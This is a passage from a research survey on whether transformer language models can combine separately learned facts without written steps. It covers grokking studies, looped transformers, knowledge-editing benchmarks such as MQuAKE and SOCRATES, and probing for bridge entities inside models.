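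Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much each solution has to store. A network that memorises must store every stated and derived fact, about 314,000 items here, while one that composes needs only the stated facts and a second copy of those that serve as second hops, at most 80,000 items in total. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that in the long run favours the solution that stores less, and the advantage of composing grows with φ. As this account predicts, a stronger penalty made the jump happen earlier.

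The ratio φ of derived to stated facts has a maximum. If every entity has b facts, each fact can continue in b ways, so the rule allows about b derived facts for each stated one. In this graph, b is about 19, counting only the facts that are used. The training text therefore contained roughly 38% of all the derived facts that the rule allows at φ = 7.2, and about 95% at φ = 18. These networks learned to fill in missing conclusions after reading a very large number of conclusions that the text included. Kassner and colleagues' composition corpus had 0.9 derived facts for every two premises, a ratio of 0.45, so by this measure BERT had little chance of learning to do the same.

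Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained similar networks on questions with two, three and four hops. The amount of training data the networks needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Introducing the questions in order of difficulty reduced the need for data but didn't remove it.

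### Composition and comparison

The network fails on isolated facts because of the order in which it looks facts up. Wang and colleagues traced the first lookup to the lower layers and the second to the upper ones. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of every fact used as a second hop, and nothing in training makes them store a fact that was never used that way. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that success on the second hop depends on the particular combinations seen in training.

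Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which only the second fact had to be a used one, point to the same conclusion. The researchers also tested the explanation directly. After normal training, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplied as internal vectors rather than as words. This extra training included no new two-hop examples, yet the network improved substantially on the questions it had been failing.

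Comparison questions avoid the problem. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each of 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, such as age, and the derived facts said which of two entities was younger, older or the same age. These questions also combine two stated facts and took grokking to learn, but this time the network succeeded on isolated facts too. It can look up both ages at the same time, in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The number of hops is the same for both kinds of question, so whether an ordinary transformer generalises depends on whether it can retrieve the premises in parallel or must retrieve them one after the other.

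In a harder version of the comparison task, the training text omitted some entities' ages and only compared those entities with others whose ages it stated. The test then asked about two entities of unknown age. For example, if Ann is younger than Bob, Carl is younger than Dan, and Bob's stated age is below Carl's, then Ann is younger than Dan. The network scored 99.3%, where guessing would get a third. It had worked out most of the missing ages during training and compared those, rather than learning to search for a proof. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, scored close to chance or below it with the facts in their prompts.

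### Raising the ratio with real facts

Real data seldom have a high ratio of derived facts to basic ones. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) put the ratio at about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and used a language model to raise it by generating more facts of both kinds. For the comparison questions, they went from 120 facts about places and 60 derived facts to 1,000 and 8,000. For the composition questions, they went from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000, a ratio of 6.25. They then trained an eight-layer network from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. Some of the added facts were false, which is harmless in this design because the network only has to combine the facts it was trained on.

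| Accuracy | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts, original data | 59% | 3% |
| Isolated facts, enlarged data | 96% | 7% |
| Used facts, enlarged data | 100% | 93% |

The paper's summary gives 95–100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only comparison reached that level on isolated facts. The example questions for comparison also have yes-or-no answers ("Are these two places in the same country?"), so 59% is little better than guessing. Abramov and colleagues suggest that composition is harder to internalise even with more data. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a more specific reason, since an ordinary transformer did not learn to compose isolated facts at any ratio they tried. The extension to real data is also limited, because a language model wrote 880 of the 1,000 facts about places and nearly all the derived ones.

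### Looped transformers

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the facts, giving them the same memory as the lower layers could help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their network share the weights of the first four. At a ratio of 12.6, the network learned to compose isolated facts, though much later than it learned to compose used ones. A network that passes its input through the same layers more than once is called a looped transformer.

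In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four layers. With a single pass through them, the network never composed isolated facts. It learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training text with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. A network with eight ordinary layers, which does as much computation as two passes through four, never learned to, however long the training lasted.

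In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter. They built two separate graphs of 500 entities each and composed facts only from the first, so no entity in the second appeared in a derived fact. A plain looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first graph and 8.3% of those about the second.

The second hop was again the obstacle, but for a new reason. After the first pass, the network had identified the bridge entity with a probability of practically 1, on both graphs. The vector h that carried this result, however, pointed in a rather different direction from w, the vector that the network uses when it reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Fu and colleagues replaced h with a mixture:

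h ← (1 − α)h + αw

A mixture with α = 0.1 raised accuracy on the second graph from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both graphs without further training. The network had stored both facts and could use them, but the first pass produced its result in a form that the second pass could not use. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for DiscoLoop, a network with this mixing built in.

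Zhang and Chen reused the two graphs in November 2026 and could not reproduce that result. They ran DiscoLoop 32 times with different settings, and it never learned to compose facts from the second graph. DiscoLoop feeds its prediction at every position into the next pass, including its first prediction of the answer. In their runs, the second pass copied that prediction and did not use the bridge. When they switched off the feedback at the answer position, two runs reached 97% and 100%. They do not know which unreported setting kept the original runs from copying.

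Looping alone is evidently not enough, and the studies suggest two reasons why it works in some cases:

| Study | Network | Derived facts per used fact | Isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight ordinary layers | Up to 18 | Never learned |
| Wang and colleagues | Four layers, used twice | 12.6 | Learned late |
| Kohli and colleagues | Four layers, used two to eight times | 7.2 | Learned |
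| Fu and colleagues | Plain looped transformer | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | Four layers, used twice | 2 or 4 | Below 10% |

Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to the ratio. But in the second and third rows, the isolated facts were a twentieth of a single graph, so their entities also appeared in many derived facts, whereas in the last two rows they never did. The table can't show whether the ratio or this overlap in entities explains the difference.

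### Training on answers and training on every word

Nearly all these experiments trained the network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn by predicting every token, including the words of the question. Zhang and Chen tested whether this difference matters, using a family of looped transformers called Baton. Baton gives the bridge to the second pass as though the network had just read the bridge's name, and two of its three variants prevent the copying that spoiled DiscoLoop.

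When trained only on answers, those two variants learned to compose facts from the second graph almost perfectly and continued to do so until training ended. When trained on every token, one variant never learned to compose these facts. The other learned to, but then lost much of the ability. Its accuracy, averaged over six runs, peaked at 78% and ended at 49%, with final values ranging from 14% to 86%.

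A model can't fully predict the words of a question, as it can the answer. After "Ann's mother's", the next word could be any relation that Ann's mother has, such as "birthplace" or "employer". The training set contains only some of these continuations, so a network can lower its error by memorising which ones occur. Zhang and Chen removed the benefit of memorising by training the network to give every possible next word equal probability, instead of predicting the observed one. Accuracy then reached a higher peak, 93%, but still fell afterwards, to 58%. It stayed at 99% or above in all six runs only when they also stopped training the network to predict the words of the two-hop questions, leaving just the answers as targets. Learning to predict the wording of two-hop questions therefore damages the second hop in these networks, but Zhang and Chen have not found out how.

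This result makes the earlier successes weaker evidence about language models, because a looped network that composes isolated facts after training on answers alone may lose that ability when trained the way language models are. However, the result comes from one sentence pattern and networks with 3.4 million parameters.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments with small models on artificial text show that it is possible for a transformer to learn a rule from examples and apply it, without help from the prompt, to premises that it read at different points in training. They can also expose a bad test, as Kassner and colleagues' controls did. A scoring method that counts blind swapping of a relation's two entities as symmetry will make that error with a model of any size. Because experimenters can replace a single vector or retrain a few layers, these experiments also yield explanations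 precise enough to look for in larger networks.

These models' failures are much harder to generalise. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks learned in fewer steps but still could not compose isolated facts. Recent language models, however, answer many unusual two-hop questions without written steps, possibly because few facts in ordinary text are isolated. A well-known fact appears in many wordings, and other sentences often build on it, so it has probably served as a second hop somewhere. An obscure fact may not have, but nobody can check this without the full training text, a problem that artificial corpora were meant to solve.

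Zhang and Chen's networks also read the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times, whereas a large language model reads most of its text once or a few times. This difference affects even basic findings about model size. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on 310,116 facts from Freebase, a large knowledge graph, and tested them on facts they had withheld. The largest model was not always the best, because larger models began to overfit with long training. On artificial graphs built from rules, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to the graph's complexity, at about 0.008 bits of complexity per parameter. This best size may reflect repeated reading of a small, fixed set of facts more than reasoning in general. The test was also fairly lenient. It offered ten possible answers, nine of them picked at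 random, and a model could probably rule out many of those just by knowing what kind of entity the relation takes.

Designs tested on artificial text have so far given modest results on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained three models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped transformer. None of these benchmarks is paired with training text that omits the conclusions being tested, so the gain doesn't show whether the model got better at combining facts it had only read separately. An experimenter can test this in a large model by teaching it invented facts after its main training, but can't then control what the model read before.

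## Trained models taught new facts

Researchers can take a model that has finished its main training, teach it new facts, such as facts about an invented person, and ask for conclusions that follow from them. Because they write all the text about these facts, they know that no document states the conclusions. With tests built from real facts, such as SOCRATES, researchers can only estimate this by searching. Models that have finished their main training are also far more capable than small networks trained from scratch, and they can usually apply the inference rule if they write out the steps.

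Some studies change real facts instead of inventing new ones, so a wrong answer can show that the model is still using the old fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught a model that gelato comes from Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome", which follows from the old fact that gelato comes from Italy. Researchers call this knowledge editing when they try to change one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone, either by fine-tuning or by calculating a change to selected weights.

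### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 pairs, the training data contained the single facts and also the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models to answer such questions. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and they tested the models on the two-hop questions. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

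All four models did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their steps, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. Since a model can improve before its answers become correct, the researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken from another question. Varying the mixture of training data did not change this result. Without the examples of written steps, explicit reasoning got much worse and latent reasoning stayed at chance.

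Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the problem inside Llama. Since the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, they trained the lower layers on the first facts and the higher layers on the second, but this didn't help. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it, such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so this attempt doesn't show whether a model that did represent the bridge entity would have completed the second hop.

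Llama did answer some questions without written steps when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated those two facts, and returned to chance when facts about ten couples did. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate names that appear in the same document. If a document mentions Russ, then his wife Hay, then her birthplace, Showing, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, even though no sentence states the conclusion. If this explanation is right, the correct answers are weak evidence of reasoning.

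### One invented fact and one real one

The same researchers tested Llama on 17 smaller sets of about 20 facts, each linking an invented person to something real. One fact stated that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and a test question asked for the release year of her favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. No training document connected Nadia with Scala's release year, and Balesni and colleagues regard the result as definitive evidence that language models can reason latently over two hops.

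Shi repeated this test and also measured the models' accuracy before they had learned anything about the invented people. Llama's accuracy rose from 8% before fine-tuning to 17% after, and Qwen 2.5's rose from 9% to 11%. The ability therefore seems real in Llama, although about half of its right answers could be lucky guesses. There was hardly any effect in Qwen.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that one real fact helps because a model has to use the bridge entity in two forms. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, but the second hop takes Hay as an input, and the two representations may not match. This doesn't explain the success with Scala, which was also an output of a fine-tuned fact.

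Results from Zhang and colleagues' small networks suggest an answer, since only the second fact had to be used. In this table, a "used" fact had appeared in the same position in a two-hop training example. The last column gives the closest case in a large model.

| First fact | Second fact | Small ordinary network | Closest case in a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Used | Learned | Two real facts |
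| Unused | Used | Learned later | An invented fact, then a real one |
| Used | Unused | Never learned | A real fact, then an invented one |
| Unused | Unused | Never learned | Two invented facts |

To find out why the first fact could be an unused one, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector representing the bridge entity in one question with the vector that the same entity produced after a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it mostly did not, first with vectors from used facts and then with vectors from unused ones. Accuracy on the matching questions rose at about the same times. The network had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, so any fact leading to the bridge could serve as a first hop.

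Llama's success with Scala fits this account if the real fact had already appeared as a second hop in its original training, which is likely for well-known facts.

### Eight rules and 46 million facts

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, used far more facts, all of them real. They further trained four models, two versions each of T5 and LLaMA-2, on 46 million triples from Wikidata. The largest, LLaMA-2-13b, reached an F1 score of about 82% when asked to recall a sample of the triples.

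They then tested eight composition rules. Four derive a country from a place of birth, death, burial or publication. Two derive the language of a work from a language that its author or performer speaks, and the last two derive a father's father and a mother's mother. For each rule, they chose 150 cases in which the training data contained both premises but not the conclusion. Training on the triples improved the models' answers up to a point, after which the models kept memorising facts without getting better at deriving conclusions.

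The models may have improved early on without applying the rules. The conclusions were missing from Wikidata, but they may have appeared in the ordinary text used in the models' earlier training. A model can also use a person's name or citizenship to guess where they died. The two language rules have exceptions too, since many authors speak several languages. When Wikidata listed more than one, He and colleagues kept one at random.

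They also tested inversion, using seven pairs of relations such as "capital" and "capital of". The models hardly improved, however many of the original facts they memorised, and He and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at inverse reasoning. However, six of the seven pairs produce questions that can have several right answers. For example, the inverse rule turns the fact that a town is in France into the question of what France contains, and the answer key accepts only that town, so even a model that inverted every fact perfectly would get a low score.

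### The reversal curse

Invented facts give clearer evidence about inversion. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" generally could not answer questions that started from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers have since found it in models trained from scratch on ordinary text or on large artificial corpora, so it isn't limited to fine-tuning. To avoid this problem when they put both facts in one document, Balesni and colleagues always put the spouse before the birthplace, so that the model could learn to predict in the direction of the question.

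The reversal curse seems to contradict Kassner and colleagues' finding that BERT reversed relations far too readily, but their corpus stated most of its symmetric facts in both directions, which gave BERT thousands of examples of reversal. BERT also learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, while the later models learn to predict the next word. The reversal curse shows that learning a fact in one direction does not by itself make it available in the other, but a model can learn to reverse facts if its training includes enough examples of reversal.

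### Editing a fact and checking its consequences

Two benchmarks applied rule-generated questions to knowledge editing. MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) changes one or more facts in a chain and tests the model with a question that depends on the whole chain. RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2024) uses symmetry, transitivity and composition to derive what else should change after a fact is edited. For example, if an edit makes Ann the sister of Bob, Bob should become Ann's brother. On both benchmarks, edited models often repeated a new fact but got its consequences wrong.

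A model's score on such a benchmark depends heavily on where the edited fact comes in the chain. If it comes last, the answer is the name that the model has just been trained to say. Shi found that the edited fact came last in 241 of 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 81% to 89% on these questions, but only 30% on questions where the edited fact comes first and the model has to continue from it.

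The high score doesn't prove that the models can combine a real fact with a new one. After 40 rounds of training on a single edit, a model may give the new name in answer to any similar question. Shi's fine-tuned models did lose many neighbouring facts, which have the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, and could still answer only 26% to 42% of those they had known before. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights, kept at least 93% of these facts. But they answered only 2% to 12% of the questions in which the edited fact was the second hop, as expected from the results of Zhang and colleagues on small networks.

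### Teaching through stories and questions

If a model can't use a fact it learned in isolation, its training could include practice in using that fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) tests this approach with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each edit, another language model writes a short background story that explains the change. The model to be edited then writes multi-hop questions that require the new fact. One copy of this model, the teacher, answers the questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate those answers, usually without seeing the story.

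The table gives Qwen3's accuracy on multi-hop questions from MQuAKE. In some runs the student learned only the teacher's answers, and in others it also learned the teacher's written reasoning.

| Training | Tested without written steps | Tested with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Single-hop questions, answers only | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Single-hop questions with reasoning | not tested | 60.8% |
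| Multi-hop questions, answers only | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Multi-hop questions with reasoning | not tested | 83.0% |

Training on multi-hop questions helped a great deal, but the model trained only on answers did much worse when it wrote out its steps. In one case it correctly recalled its new fact, that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but then labeled it fictional and reverted to what it had learned before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the implausibility of such edits. They also built a more realistic set, FictBio, with changes such as a company appointing an invented person as its head. On questions that combine two or three of these new facts, accuracy was 72% without written steps and 99% with them.

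These results show that the training makes edits more useful, but they aren't clean evidence of inference. One of the training questions asks for the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling, after an edit that makes him head of McDonald's. Learning the answer trains the student both to reverse the new fact and to combine it with an old one. If a test question asks for the same slogan, the training text already contains its conclusion. Gao and colleagues also test reworded questions, but rewording a question doesn't change its conclusion.

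Shi found this problem with CaKE, an editor that trains on practice questions written by a language model. CaKE's gains over ordinary fine-tuning came entirely from questions whose answers were in its training text. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also suggests that better recall of facts doesn't always mean better use of them. Models edited with CaKE recalled single facts slightly better than those edited with a rival method but did worse on multi-hop questions.

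Shi also tried a version of Gao and colleagues' method, with about five practice questions per edit. It scored 34% to 38% when the edited fact came first, only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. This wasn't a full replication, since the models were much smaller and the teacher saw only the bare fact. Gao and colleagues had found that bare facts work less well than stories, partly because they led to scepticism in the teacher's reasoning, which sometimes included remarks that it was only going along with what the user had told it.

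### Is the problem reasoning or storage?

A model that fails these tests may reason well, but only with facts it has stored in a suitable form. Fine-tuning may teach it to reproduce a new fact without storing the fact in that form.

Shi tested this by replacing one vector. In the gelato question, the model must resolve the phrase "the country where gelato originated" to Portugal before it can look up the capital. Shi replaced the vector at the end of such phrases with the one the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal". In Qwen 2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore still worked in many cases, but fine-tuning had not given it the right input.

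Shi then built this correction into the training, in a method called LEGIBLE. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "gelato's country of origin", and e is the original model's vector for "Portugal". A second penalty keeps the vectors for other subjects from changing. The training includes no two-hop questions. The table shows accuracy on the 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first.

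| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Stricter marking, which rejects any answer that also names the bridge or the old answer, lowers every score but leaves LEGIBLE well ahead. LEGIBLE also raised accuracy on RippleEdits from 26–30% to 49–63%. On the test with invented people and real things, Llama improved from 17% to 49%. It could not have done much better than 67%, its score when the question named the real thing directly.

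Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found something similar when both facts were new to the model. They used real facts about drugs, genes and academic papers that were so obscure that the models got about 95% of them wrong before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, six models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. The researchers then copied the head entity's vector from one layer to another. This added no new information, but accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%.

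These higher scores are an upper limit, because Dai and colleagues chose the layers that worked best. Some of their questions also have many right answers. One asks which gene or protein is expressed in an embryo, and the answer key accepts only IGFBP3. Still, many of the models clearly contained information they weren't using. It is less clear how to fix this. Dai and colleagues trained the middle layers to resemble later ones, which nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in Qwen 2.5. When Shi tried the same method on MQuAKE, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

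The storage explanation is therefore well supported for bridge entities that the model learned about in its original training. It is harder to apply when both facts are invented, because LEGIBLE needs the original model's vector for the bridge, and a model that was never trained on text about Hay has no established representation of her to use as a target. Shi's experiments don't include this case.

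Pretraining can also leave facts in a form that models can't use to answer multi-step questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned these facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning only taught them to answer questions. The models recalled up to 97% of the facts about people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, but correctly answered at most 2% of two-hop questions about them, such as when a person's friend was born.

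Karmim and colleagues also added two-hop sentences about some of the people to the main training text. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for those people, including ones left out of the fine-tuning, but did not raise it for the others. The models may have recalled some of these answers rather than inferred them, since the added sentences could have stated them. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1%, so the models had not learned a general way to chain facts.

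Large models have a milder version of the same problem with facts from their original training. Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen 2.5 on facts it already knew, then tested it on two-hop questions whose second relation was not in this training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 57%. The original training had evidently left some facts in a form that the model could recall but not use in multi-step reasoning.

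Accuracy also depends on the network's design. When Zhang and colleagues trained a looped version of their network, accuracy on questions that combined two unused facts rose from almost zero to 84%. A version trained on English sentences based on Wikidata reached 66%. Without looping, a transformer may need to store such facts twice. If so, this requirement itself limits latent reasoning, although a model can get around it by writing down the bridge.

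## Real facts whose combination appears in no known document

Facts learned in pretraining make a fairer test of latent reasoning than facts added by fine-tuning, but the pretraining text may already state the conclusion that a question asks for. When that text is private, outsiders can only estimate whether it does. They either search large public corpora for documents that mention both the question's head entity and its answer, or ask about very unusual combinations of facts.

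### Compositional Celebrities

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2023) chose pairs of facts that are easy to find but that few people have a reason to put together. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 two-hop questions. Each starts from a famous person's place or date of birth and asks for a fact about that place or date, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Justin Bieber was born.

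The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose single-hop questions it answers correctly. For GPT-3 the gap was about 40%, and it hardly changed between the smallest version and the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. Larger versions recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. Results also varied widely by question type. GPT-3 answered only about 1% of the Nobel Prize questions correctly, although it got about 80% of the component single-hop questions right.

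With a gap of 40%, GPT-3 still appeared to combine the facts correctly in 60% of cases. Researchers who later searched Dolma, a public training corpus, found the head and answer entities together in at least one document for 85% of the questions. Such overlap is hard to avoid with celebrities because so many pages discuss them. If a question asks for the capital of the country where an actor was born, some page probably mentions both the actor and that city, for example in a report on a film premiere there. GPT-3 may therefore have been worse at combining facts than the gap suggests.

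### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

The most thorough attempt to remove such questions is Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024, revised 2025). Their dataset, SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), has 7,232 questions.

They started by choosing relations that people seldom write about together. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. This combination is unusual, but choosing unusual combinations isn't enough. The answer is the United States, which many pages mention alongside Johansson for other reasons, so a model could answer correctly from that association without knowing anything about the Olympics.

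The next step was to search about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and remove every question whose head and answer entities appeared together in any document. This is stricter than searching for the conclusion itself, since it removes a question even when the two names occur in unrelated sentences. If no document contains both names, none can state the conclusion using those names, and the model has had no direct opportunity to associate them.

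Public corpora only approximate a closed model's training data, so the researchers also searched the web for the two names. Search engines cover pages that the corpora lack, and a developer may have collected many of them.

A model can also guess an answer it has never seen next to the head entity. To detect this, Yang and colleagues deleted the head entity from the prompt. Without Johansson's name, the Olympics question no longer identifies a year, so a model that still answers "the United States" is probably naming the most frequent host. Questions a model gets right in this form don't count as evidence of reasoning. They also removed questions in which part of a name gives the answer away, as "University of Tokyo" would in a question about Tokyo.

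Deleting the name doesn't detect guesses that depend on it. A model with no information about a person called Kurosawa can still guess that the person is Japanese, and it associates Japanese names with Tokyo and the yen. One possible control is to ask about people whose names suggest the wrong country.

### Measuring composability

Composability is the compositionality gap turned around:

composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose single facts the model knows

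Both counts leave out the questions that the model can guess. Suppose a model can recall both facts for 600 of a dataset's 1,000 questions. It can guess the answers to 40 of those with the head entity deleted, which leaves 560. If it answers 42 of the 560 correctly without written steps and 518 with them, its latent composability is 42/560, or 7.5%, and its explicit composability is 518/560, or 92.5%.

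Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because each model is scored on a different set of questions. A model that knows only the most famous facts is tested only on those, which may be the easiest to combine.

### Countries and years

The invented numbers above are close to the real ones. GPT-4o had a latent composability of 7.6% on SOCRATES and an explicit composability of 92.8%. It could recall the facts and combine them when it wrote out the steps, but it could rarely combine them internally.

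Latent composability depended almost entirely on the kind of bridge entity. The best models scored more than 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. Years are the bridges in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), so the low overall figure of 7.6% mainly measures how well GPT-4o could look something up by a year it had not written down. On a dataset with equal numbers of country and year questions, a model with these two scores would get about 43%.

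The filter may have contributed to this imbalance. A person's name often appears alongside facts about their country, so a search for shared documents will remove many questions with country bridges but fewer that link a person to an unrelated event in their birth year.

The reason countries are so much easier isn't settled. One explanation comes from the small networks of Zhang and colleagues, which could combine two facts only if their training data included the second fact used as a second hop. Text about people often goes on from their country to facts about it, such as its language or government, and much less often from their birth year to that year's Olympics. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that a model stores nationality as a prominent part of its information about a person but retrieves the exact birth year only when needed.

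Yang and colleagues also measured the filter's effect by testing models on questions that had not passed it, and scores were about three times higher. Shortcuts must explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Entities that appear in the same document are also more likely to be famous, and models may have stored facts about famous entities in a form that is easier to combine. A cleaner comparison would match the questions by how often each entity occurs.

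### Looking for the bridge inside the model

If a model reaches the answer through the bridge entity, its activations should contain some trace of that entity. Finding one would be evidence of multi-step reasoning, even if researchers don't know what the training text contained.

Yang and colleagues had looked for such traces in an earlier study of LLaMA-2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts that combined facts in 52 different ways. In the prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", they took the vector x at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then decoded it as if it were the network's final output, and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder":

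recall = log softmax(W · norm(x))[first token of the bridge's name]

Here norm rescales the vector as the network does before its output, and W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To test whether the description caused the recall, the researchers changed the song to "Thriller" or changed "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". In the 7-billion-parameter model, recall was higher with the correct description than with a different song in up to 71% of cases, and higher than with a different relation in up to 63%, where chance would give 50%.

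This is reasonable evidence for the first hop, but the 71% came from the last of the model's 32 layers. The model can't use what its last layer computes at one word when it processes later words in the prompt, so a bridge entity that appears only in that layer is too late for the second hop. Recall increased gradually through the layers, and the useful part of the effect is probably smaller than the peak.

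For the second hop, they artificially increased the recall of Stevie Wonder, and in about 60% of cases the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases. That is more than the 25% expected if each effect occurred half the time by chance, but two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the average gives no sign that success on the first hop goes with success on the second. The evidence was much stronger for some combinations of relations. For up to 23% of combinations, both effects occurred together in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but not at the second.

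In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the order in which models perform the hops. They used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from inside the model into a new prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model describes John Lennon when given the vector from "the performer of 'Imagine'", the vector contains the bridge entity. They found that models identified the bridge in early layers and the answer in later ones. They attribute failures to the model sometimes identifying the bridge only after the layers that store the second fact.

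To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the network another chance to perform the second lookup. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. This figure is an upper limit, as in the similar experiment by Dai and colleagues. Like the success of looped networks, the result still suggests that depth is part of the problem.

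Real models may not follow such a neat sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the idea that each hop has its own place in the order of layers, and describes a more intuition-like process instead. Finding both the bridge and the answer inside a model isn't enough to show that it used the bridge to reach the answer. If a researcher can read the answer from an earlier layer than the bridge, a lookup through the bridge is unlikely to have produced it.

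SOCRATES let researchers connect these internal traces with success on questions that had passed the filter. Using Patchscopes, Yang and colleagues found that models formed a representation of the bridge more often on question types with higher composability. This fits the idea that models use the country as an intermediate step when they answer country questions. A correlation can't prove this, since a model might represent a person's country simply because it associates the country with the person's name.

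The researchers also studied OLMo, whose developers have released both its training text, Dolma, and copies of the model saved during training. They could search Dolma to see which names appeared together, rather than having to estimate this. The saved copies showed that latent reasoning emerged during training. OLMo is therefore the best evidence that a language model can learn to combine separately stated facts from ordinary text, although it is far weaker than GPT-4o.

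Even when the prompt supplies the facts, the ability to combine them seems to emerge only in large models trained on a lot of text. On the birth-year questions of *Physics of Language Models*, every model scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. When finding the year took two hops, only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

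### Chains of unrelated facts

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested them on chains of real facts linked by numbers. A typical question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Others use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year.

Unlike the SOCRATES filter, Greenblatt's method guards against shortcuts by relying on arbitrary combinations of facts, without searching documents for the names. A page about Tesla might mention copper, but his work doesn't make the element whose atomic number matches his age at death especially likely to appear. An association between names would usually suggest a wrong answer, so it matters less whether the names appear in the same document than it does for a question about an actor's country.

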